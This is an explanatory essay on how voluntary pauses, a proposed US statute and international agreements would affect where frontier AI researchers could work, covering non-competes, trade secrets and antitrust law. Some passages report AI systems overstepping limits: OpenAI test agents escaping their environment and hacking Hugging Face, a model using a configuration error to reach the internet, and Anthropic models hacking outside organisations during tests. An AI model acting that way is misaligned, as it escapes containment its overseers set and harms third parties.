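# How the legal reach of an AI slowdown shapes where frontier researchers could go

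## Three kinds of AI slowdown and four places a researcher could go

An AI slowdown is a deliberate limit on training or developing the most capable general AI models of the day, known as frontier models. A company can adopt one voluntarily, a legislature can impose one by statute, or several governments can agree on one. The few companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Training such a model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of data, and staff who know how to run the process. A government can order a firm to leave its chips idle, but the staff can resign and look for the same work elsewhere. Whether they may lawfully do it there depends on whom the slowdown binds.

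### Frontier researchers

A frontier researcher is someone whose skills a lab needs to train the most capable general models. Nobody has a reliable count. Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* (2025) gave a range from a dozen people to a thousand. Mediafax's Romanian report *Salarii de un milion de dolari pe an și bonusuri uriașe* (May 2026) put the number at a few hundred researchers and technical leaders. For China alone, a headhunter in 华尔街见闻's article on the bidding for AI staff, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, estimated that 200 people could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. These are all guesses, and headhunters benefit when talent seems scarce, but the figures suggest there are hundreds of frontier researchers rather than tens of thousands.

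Labs can recruit from a much larger pool. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* tracked authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which had 25,677 authors in 2025. In a sample of more than 10,000, 34 per cent worked in the United States and 41 per cent in China, compared with 46 and 27 per cent in 2022. Most of these authors have never trained a frontier model, so the figures show where the wider profession works but are weak evidence of where the few hundred people at the top do. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports from the same data that only about a third of the roughly 3,500 sampled researchers working in the United States took their first degree there. Where someone studied doesn't establish their citizenship, but the figure suggests that a rule for US citizens would cover a rather different group from a rule for everyone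 working in the United States.

Most of what a researcher carries from one employer to the next is unwritten. Chinese engineers speak of a "recipe", which according to 华尔街见闻 means the size of the model, the mix of data, the order of the training steps and the small tricks that make a run succeed. People learn these things from failed runs, and one full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more in computing. The article's example is Zhou Chang, who worked at Alibaba on pretraining for models that handle both images and text, then joined its rival ByteDance in 2024. It credits him with the rapid gains behind ByteDance's video model Seedance. Outsiders can't tell how much of that was due to Zhou and how much to ByteDance's money and chips, but firms clearly pay researchers as if the individual makes a difference.

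For this reason, a slowdown may slow the firms it binds much more than it slows the world. Suppose a slowdown stops the frontier work of 100 researchers, and 40 of them join employers outside its reach, where scarcer chips halve their output. Those 40 then do the work of 20, so the world loses the output of 80 researchers instead of 100. This estimate leaves out what the 40 teach their new colleagues. If the new employer was well behind, that teaching could add more than the 40 researchers' own output, and a slowdown in one place would then speed up work in another.

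### Three kinds of slowdown

A voluntary pause is a lab's own decision to stop or limit its frontier work. For example, a lab might stop training its newest model for a few weeks while it tightens its safeguards. The pause binds the lab but doesn't restrict a researcher who resigns, except as their employment contract provides.

A US statute would bind whomever Congress named in it, including labs that never wanted to pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes one that would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The bill was introduced in September 2026 and was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it that autumn. Congress can write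 such a law as a territorial rule, which covers only conduct inside the United States, or extend it to US persons abroad. "US person" broadly means a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere, a firm organised under US law, or anyone in the United States, though each law has its own definition.

A shared restriction is a treaty, or a set of matching national laws, under which several countries limit frontier work at once. None exists. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither comes with enforcement or verification. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on 19 November. The next day, President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would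 set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would contain or when negotiations would start. The meeting's one substantive point, that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing has not asked for a slowdown either. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Communist Party's theory journal warned that month of a threat to human survival from AI but did not call for slower development.

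### Four exits, and when an exit is empty

An exit is an employer or place where a researcher could continue the work that the slowdown stops. The nearest is a US startup, or an established US lab that did not pause. The second is a foreign office of a US firm, where the researcher may be able to keep the same employer. The third is a lab in an allied country with no American parent company. The fourth is an employer in China or the Gulf states, where governments want their own frontier AI.

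An exit is open if the researcher can lawfully take it and do frontier work there. It is closed if the law forbids the move or the work. It is empty if the law allows both the move and the work, but the employer lacks the chips or money for frontier training. An exit can be open to one researcher and closed to a colleague because some rules depend on citizenship.

Anyone who reads only the rules about people can easily miss empty exits. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, adds that shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.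 A rule like this doesn't forbid an engineer to take a job in Kuala Lumpur. But if Washington refused the licences, a locally owned employer there could run out of chips while an American company in the same city kept receiving them.

Private contracts can also delay a researcher's move. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for a time after leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was holding some of its AI researchers to clauses of six to twelve months, on full salary. These researchers can still move once the clause expires, but a year is a long time in this field, and any recipe they know loses value in the meantime.

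### Five links between a rule and a researcher

A rule's legal reach is the set of people, firms, places and goods it binds. For a country's rule to apply to a case, some fact must link the case to that country. Five such links matter for frontier research.

The simplest kind of slowdown is territorial. A ban on frontier training inside the United States binds everyone who works there, regardless of nationality, and nobody who works elsewhere.

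Nationality or residence lets a state bind its own citizens, and often its permanent residents, after they have left the country.

A limit can reach a foreign office through the company that owns it. If US law made an American lab responsible for its subsidiaries, the lab would have to apply the same limit to its London office.

The rule applies to the hardware because of where the chips come from. When the United States allows advanced chips to be exported, it can attach conditions that may still apply in a data centre that no American owns.

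A government can regulate foreign firms by setting conditions for selling to its residents, as the European Union's AI Act does. The Act also uses a compute threshold, imposing stricter duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Rules based on territory or nationality can restrict the researcher directly, and a researcher who breaks them can be committing an offence. Rules based on ownership, chips or market access mainly restrict the employer. Under these rules, the researcher can usually still take the job but the employer can't offer frontier work, so they produce empty exits more often than closed ones.

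Four invented researchers show how the links apply to different people. All of them train frontier models for the same US lab. Hannah, Vikram and Wenjie work in its San Francisco office. Hannah is a US citizen, Vikram is an Indian citizen with a green card (US permanent residence), and Wenjie is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Owen is a British citizen in the lab's London office.

| Researcher | Links to the United States in the present job | Personal link that remains after a move to a foreign-owned lab abroad |
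|---|---|---|
| Hannah | Territory, nationality, ownership of the employer | Nationality |
| Vikram | Territory, residence, ownership of the employer | Residence, while he keeps the green card |
| Wenjie | Territory, ownership of the employer | None |
| Owen | Ownership of the employer | None |

American law can again reach any of the four through the chips their next employer uses and the markets it sells in. A purely territorial rule would cover Hannah, Vikram and Wenjie equally for as long as they stay in San Francisco, and would not cover Owen. Even while all three are there, Wenjie's practical position differs because his right to remain in the country depends on his job, and resigning would start a time limit on his stay.

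### The argument that a pause pushes research abroad

The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave the best-known statement of this argument in 2023, in an online debate among people who nearly all thought AI dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of that debate, reproduces her list of the effects she expected. Put in order, her premises are these:

1. A pause that governments might really adopt would leave some capable countries out, because each country gains by staying outside.
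2. Governments outside the pause would use the time to attract AI investment and research.
3. Some researchers in the pausing countries would want to go on, and could, by joining labs with headquarters outside. With remote work they might not even have to leave home.
4. Those labs would have the hardware they need.
5. The researchers who left would be the least concerned with safety, and the countries that received them would also be less careful.

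Belrose concludes that a pause would shift frontier work towards less careful people and places. Progress outside the pausing countries would then put pressure on them to end the pause.

No government has so far agreed to a pause with any other, which supports the premise about countries staying out. The premise about who would leave is plausible, since a researcher who agrees with a pause has less reason to escape it. Some lab employees do agree. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the Sanders and Casar bill. But signing on to a bill is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career, and their support does not show how many of their colleagues would stay.

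The premise that researchers could go on with the work holds only under some laws. Under a territorial rule, Hannah could fly to Abu Dhabi and resume her work the next week, if an employer there had the chips. Under a rule that also covered US persons abroad, she would commit an offence by doing so, and so would Vikram while he remained a permanent resident. Wenjie could still leave and do the same work, so the drain that Belrose predicted would be mostly of foreign staff.

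Whether remote work is legal depends on how the law is worded. A law that forbids large training runs on American soil leaves Hannah free to direct a run in another country from her home in the United States. If the law instead forbids anyone in the United States to take part in frontier development, she can't legally do that. Belrose also expected illegal labs to grow up inside the pausing countries and rent hardware abroad. That prediction applies even under a broad law, but it concerns how well a state can detect offenders, which is a separate problem from what work the law allows.

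An older version of the worry does not depend on researchers moving. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole argued in 2023, in R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, that a unilateral halt would erode democracies' advantage over China. Even if all four researchers stayed at home and stopped working on AI, Chinese labs would continue with the people they already have. A law that applies to US persons abroad answers much of Belrose's point about departing staff, but only Chinese participation or limits on chips would address continued work in China.

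Supporters of a pause mostly reply that they never meant one with such a narrow reach. According to Astral Codex Ten, the participants broadly agreed that a successful pause would involve governments tracking advanced chips at home, banning their export to countries that stayed out, and applying the kind of diplomatic pressure that supports nuclear non-proliferation. Researchers could still move to those countries, but the export bans would keep advanced chips from reaching them there. According to the review, this probably wouldn't work for long, because China's own chips would eventually be good enough. Trump made a similar point in November 2026 when, according to KJZZ, he told reporters that China makes chips too.

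David Manheim, who argued for a pause in the same debate, wanted to reserve hostile measures such as chip restrictions for countries that refused either to cooperate with regulators or to set up their own. He also defended imperfect treaties, arguing that nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than they would have without cooperation, and that the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and on human cloning have largely worked. He later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to reach than he had argued from the nuclear case.

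Other supporters would accept a pause that binds only the leaders, provided it is short and well timed. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for slightly less than two years and still be ahead at the end. But nobody knows how large the lead is, and it shrinks whenever a researcher takes a recipe to a rival during the pause.

Some heads of labs say they would support a slowdown if others joined it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would also stop, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders and Casar's bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and export controls. Critics and supporters therefore agree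 more about the weakness of a narrow pause than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about whether a wide one is possible and how much harm it would do. Belrose thought that a global pause strict enough to succeed would need some degree of global tyranny, while Astral Codex Ten considered it far more likely that governments would fail to sign the treaty, or that it would not work. Both positions concern a pause that covers nearly everyone. A US law that applies to citizens abroad, or an agreement among allies who control the supply of chips, would need much less power than that. Either would still close some of the destinations on which Belrose's argument relies, or leave them with little to offer researchers.

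## A voluntary pause by a few US labs

When a lab pauses, it cancels or postpones training runs on chips it owns or rents. Its staff can't do those runs on their own, because the lab controls the computing clusters, the code and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The pause applies in every office the company owns, so Owen in London has to stop when Hannah, Vikram and Wenjie do.

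The pause applies to all four only while they work for a lab that has agreed to it. In California, an employer or employee can normally end an employment contract at any time. If Hannah resigns, a new employer that never agreed to pause can put her on a frontier training run in her first week. In August 2026, while OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company had to prepare for the same kind of development happening elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

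A lab can also drop its commitment to pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safety conditions for building more capable models, used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No outsider could have enforced the old pledge. A government order can be enforced, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount this episode in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.

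### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

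According to OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company responded to the incident by immediately stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the projects one by one and let some resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

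On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Eleven days later many Astra projects were still waiting for secure environments.

Much of OpenAI's research continued during these weeks. Staff ran smaller training experiments to see how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, and engineers rebuilt the environments in which models train. Projects on safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) moved to the new environments first. So a researcher who wanted to keep working with frontier models could often do so without leaving the company, though perhaps on a different problem.

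A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

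Anthropic paused less of its work. After disclosing in July that its models had hacked outside organisations during tests, it paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and some internal tests. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that, in the same post, Anthropic said it was resuming the cyber evaluations and temporarily reassigning 150 product engineers, mainly to security work. Because these engineers build products for customers, their reassignment shows little about what happened to the researchers who train models.

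The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November directly affects those researchers. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident prompted the decision.

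By early December, both of OpenAI's training pauses had ended and Anthropic's delay was still running. None of the reports on them names a researcher who left either lab to continue the paused work elsewhere. The departure that drew the most attention that autumn was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits him with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

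The lack of reported departures is weak evidence about a longer pause. OpenAI's stoppages ended before most people could have negotiated a new job, and everyone kept their salary. Some staff also wanted a slowdown, including those who had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Neither company was trying to stop frontier work altogether, and Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

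A reputation for caution may even help a lab recruit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited joined because of some responsible practice. thezvi suspects that some candidates say this because they know Anthropic wants people who fit its culture. Even if Amodei is right, a lab that attracts cautious people can still lose the impatient ones Belrose's argument is about.

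### Leaving a lab in California

Californian law makes it easy for researchers to move to a rival lab. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, voids any contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court rejected employers' argument that narrow restraints should be allowed. Since 2024 it has also been illegal for an employer to put a void non-compete clause in a contract or try to enforce one, even if the employee signed it in another state.

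One exception that matters to AI labs is that a person who sells a business can make a binding promise to the buyer not to compete with that business. If a lab bought Vikram's startup and hired him as part of the deal, he could be bound by a non-compete clause even though his colleague Hannah was not.

Apart from that case, Hannah, Vikram and Wenjie could resign on a Friday and start the next Monday at a lab that had not paused, though Wenjie's new employer would first have to file a visa petition for him. They could probably take colleagues with them, since a California appeals court in 2018 refused to enforce a clause that barred departing employees from recruiting former coworkers. But they may not work for a rival before they resign.

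Other states give researchers less protection. New York courts, for example, will enforce a non-compete clause that they consider reasonable. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal antitrust agency, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all such clauses nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. It now challenges individual employers whose clauses it considers unfair. A frontier researcher's freedom to leave thus depends a good deal on which state they work in, though the largest US labs have their main research staff in California, where the ban is strictest.

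### Trade secrets and unvested shares

Hannah can use her skills at a new lab, but not her old lab's trade secrets, even if she memorised them instead of copying files. A trade secret is information that has value because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much of a training recipe fits that description. Even the knowledge that a method failed can qualify, because it would save a rival the cost of the experiment.

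The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over stolen secrets, but it doesn't let a court simply forbid someone to take a job. The court can attach conditions to the new job if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, but the person's knowledge of them isn't enough. California's courts have likewise rejected the theory that an employee who knows secrets will inevitably disclose them to a new employer and should therefore be barred from working there.

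Two lawsuits by Elon Musk's lab xAI, now often called SpaceXAI, show how this works. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that it had hired away staff to get xAI's secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it described the departing employees' actions but did not show wrongdoing by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a revised complaint.

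A researcher who copies files before leaving can therefore lose months, while one who takes nothing can usually start at once. The new employer can hire from a paused lab as long as it doesn't ask for secrets or use them, but this is hard to enforce. If Hannah recommends a data mix at her new lab, her old one will rarely learn of it, and would struggle to prove that she hadn't worked it out afresh. The law is probably better at stopping researchers from taking a whole recipe than at stopping them from gradually passing on their judgement about what is worth trying.

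Unvested shares discourage researchers from leaving but don't prevent it. Labs pay researchers partly in shares or similar rights that become theirs in stages, commonly over four years. Suppose Hannah received a grant worth $8 million that vests in equal yearly parts over that period. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $6 million. A rival that wants her badly enough can replace that money, though this makes her more expensive to hire.

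The incentive to stay for unvested shares also depends on the share price. Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion on 19 November 2026, its first day on the stock market, and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. An unvested holding worth $6 million on the first day would have shrunk to about $3.9 million. A long pause that worried investors could cause a similar fall, and researchers would then give up less money by leaving, just as the work stopped.

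### Leaving a lab in London

Owen's position is different because English courts enforce non-compete clauses that go no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest. Confidential knowledge of how to train a frontier model would probably qualify as such an interest. British employers also use garden leave, under which an employee who has given notice stays on full pay but does no work and may not start another job.

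Suppose Owen's contract has three months' notice and a six-month non-compete. If his lab puts him on garden leave during his notice, he can't start at a rival for nine months, or six if the contract counts the leave towards the non-compete period. Either wait is much longer than any of the 2026 pauses, so he would gain nothing by resigning in response to one. The year-long non-competes that Google DeepMind has used for some staff would outlast all but a very long pause.

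Moving to California might not free a researcher in Britain from a non-compete clause. Californian law makes such clauses unenforceable wherever the employee signed them, but his old employer could still seek an injunction in London, and an English judge would not be bound by Californian law. The British government proposed capping non-compete clauses at three months in 2023 but never legislated. In November 2025 it opened a new consultation, with a complete ban among the options. A ban would make it easier for British staff to leave a paused lab, although the government's aim was to help workers and new businesses.

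### When a startup is an open exit

Established labs outside the pause already have the chips for frontier work, but a startup must first raise the money to buy or rent them.

Anthropic began this way. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 and raised $124 million that May, enough at the time to begin work on large models. According to KTVU, its stock-market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, about 650 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the increase in the money needed to compete, since a mature company raises money for many purposes, but nobody could now hope to match the leading labs with $124 million.

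Two newer companies have raised billions. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion by September and another $2 billion by April 2025, when Google Cloud agreed to supply it with Google's AI chips. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team drawn largely from OpenAI, and raised about $2 billion that July.

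If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for $2 an hour, $2 billion buys a billion chip-hours, or about 114,000 chips for a year. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would perform roughly 1.4 × 10^27 operations, about 140 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. That would be a very large training run, but it would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for salaries or for the failed experiments that normally come first. Thinking Machines has since sought far more computing power. In March 2026 it announced an agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing systems, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, with the first to arrive in early 2027. A researcher who joined in 2025 would have waited more than a year for hardware on that scale. By the time of the announcement, two of the company's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had returned to OpenAI.

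Periodic Labs offers little opportunity for general frontier work. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, announced the company in September 2025 with $300 million to build AI that runs experiments in materials science. At the same assumed prices, $300 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations. The founders can do valuable research with that, and they never set out to build the most capable general model. But if Hannah joined them, she couldn't finish the training run that her lab had stopped.

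The time it takes to found a company matters as much as the money. Safe Superintelligence took about three months to raise its first $1 billion and Thinking Machines took about five to raise $2 billion, and both had unusually famous founders. A pause of 11 days or six weeks would end before a new company could rent its first large cluster. Researchers would seriously consider a startup only if they expected the pause to last most of a year, or if the startup already existed and had its chips.

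### Why the labs cannot close the exit themselves

Pausing labs might try to keep their researchers from leaving by agreeing not to hire from one another. Such a no-poach agreement is illegal under US antitrust law unless it is reasonably necessary to a wider, legitimate collaboration. In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to approach one another's employees with job offers. The companies settled at once and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. Employees then brought a class action, and in 2015 Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel agreed to pay $415 million to end it.

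A no-poach agreement between pausing labs would also achieve very little. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused, a researcher who moved from one to the other would find the same work stopped there. Only the labs that were still training could keep researchers from leaving to continue that work, by refusing to hire them, but those labs gain the most from hiring.

The labs could instead try to bring everyone into the pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why their lawyers might object. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification, and a standard example is an agreement to limit output. A joint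 pause is in form an agreement by competitors to stop developing products.

The labs' legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could find it illegal per se. A third option is for each lab to contract separately with the same auditor, who decides when a pause begins. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. He also points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause more likely to hold are also the clearest proof of an agreement.

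Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its worst risks fall on people who have no dealings with the labs. But a lab that relied on that argument could face years of litigation and triple damages, and that prospect may stop it from signing.

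Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, and the heads of the other three labs endorsed variations of his proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But publicly supporting an idea is not a commitment to act on it, and OpenAI's summer pauses came before the essay and followed its own security failure. The plaintiffs will need more evidence to show that those pauses were part of a conspiracy.

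Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had anticipated the difficulty. He proposed three steps, and said that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress. First, each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. This involves no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to do it on its own. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which could be the sort of output restriction that Felstead describes. Amodei called some of this coordination "legally challenging" and said it would need government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

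The labs have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading firms to keep competitors out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports the same worry among lawmakers and some smaller technology companies. The worry is reasonable because established labs could use limits on progress to protect their lead. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* mentions an existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Existing law gives the labs only partial protection, though, because a pause is an agreement to do less research.

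The accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. According to an Associated Press report, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these measures limits the pace of development or hiring. A president also cannot exempt companies from the Sherman Act by signing a document with them, so the accord leaves the antitrust risk of a joint pause unchanged.

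An exemption from Congress would remove that risk, but the pause would still bind only the labs that joined it. If even one well-funded lab stayed out, Hannah would have somewhere to go. Amodei accepts this point in his essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. He says the most effective way to slow the pace is to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation also covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily. Felstead notes that a statute would largely solve the antitrust problem too, since firms that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. It would also apply to the rival ready to hire Hannah, as long as that rival trained its models in the United States.

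## A US statute that stops at the border

A statute covering every US frontier company would bind the rival that was ready to hire Hannah. But if it applied only inside the United States, it would do little to restrict her own lab's London office. A voluntary pause has roughly the opposite effect, because it stops work at all of a lab's offices but leaves rivals free to recruit. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, is useful for working out which options a compulsory but domestic slowdown would leave researchers.

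### What the bill would stop

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Its permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' one-page summary from three weeks earlier also included systems that match human performance.

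The pause matters more to people now working at the labs, since it would stop projects already under way. The House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Much safety research depends on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The pause could therefore stop safety work that OpenAI prioritized when it restarted projects in the summer of 2026.

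The pause would begin at once and, with no set end date, last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau didn't open until a year later and didn't issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013. A president who disliked the AI law could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

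Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A researcher who wanted to do frontier work in the United States would then have to do it at a chartered company.

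A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation, along with the assets and intellectual property involved. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could face up to 20 years in prison if they acted recklessly. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Hannah makes no decisions for her company, so the ban is probably the greater threat to her, unless she resigned and ran a large training job on rented chips herself. If the ban applied only in the United States, it would give her a strong reason to leave the country.

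The bill, or one like it, has little chance of becoming law before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it was still with the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, then called on the party to put a pause at the top of its agenda from its first day in control. But bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the House and Senate versions unless they pass by 3 January 2027. Trump could veto a new version, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard.

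### How courts read a statute that does not mention other countries

US courts presume that an Act of Congress applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Judges justify this presumption against extraterritoriality on the grounds that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind and that applying American law abroad can cause conflicts with other governments.

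The Supreme Court gave the presumption its modern force in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors had bought the bank's shares in Australia and sued for securities fraud in New York. Some of the alleged deception had taken place at a subsidiary in Florida. The Court still ruled against them, because the statute concerned purchases and sales of securities in the United States and they had bought their shares in Australia.

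*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the test in two steps. A court first asks whether Congress clearly indicated that the provision applies abroad. If it didn't, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If so, the provision can apply even if other conduct occurred abroad.

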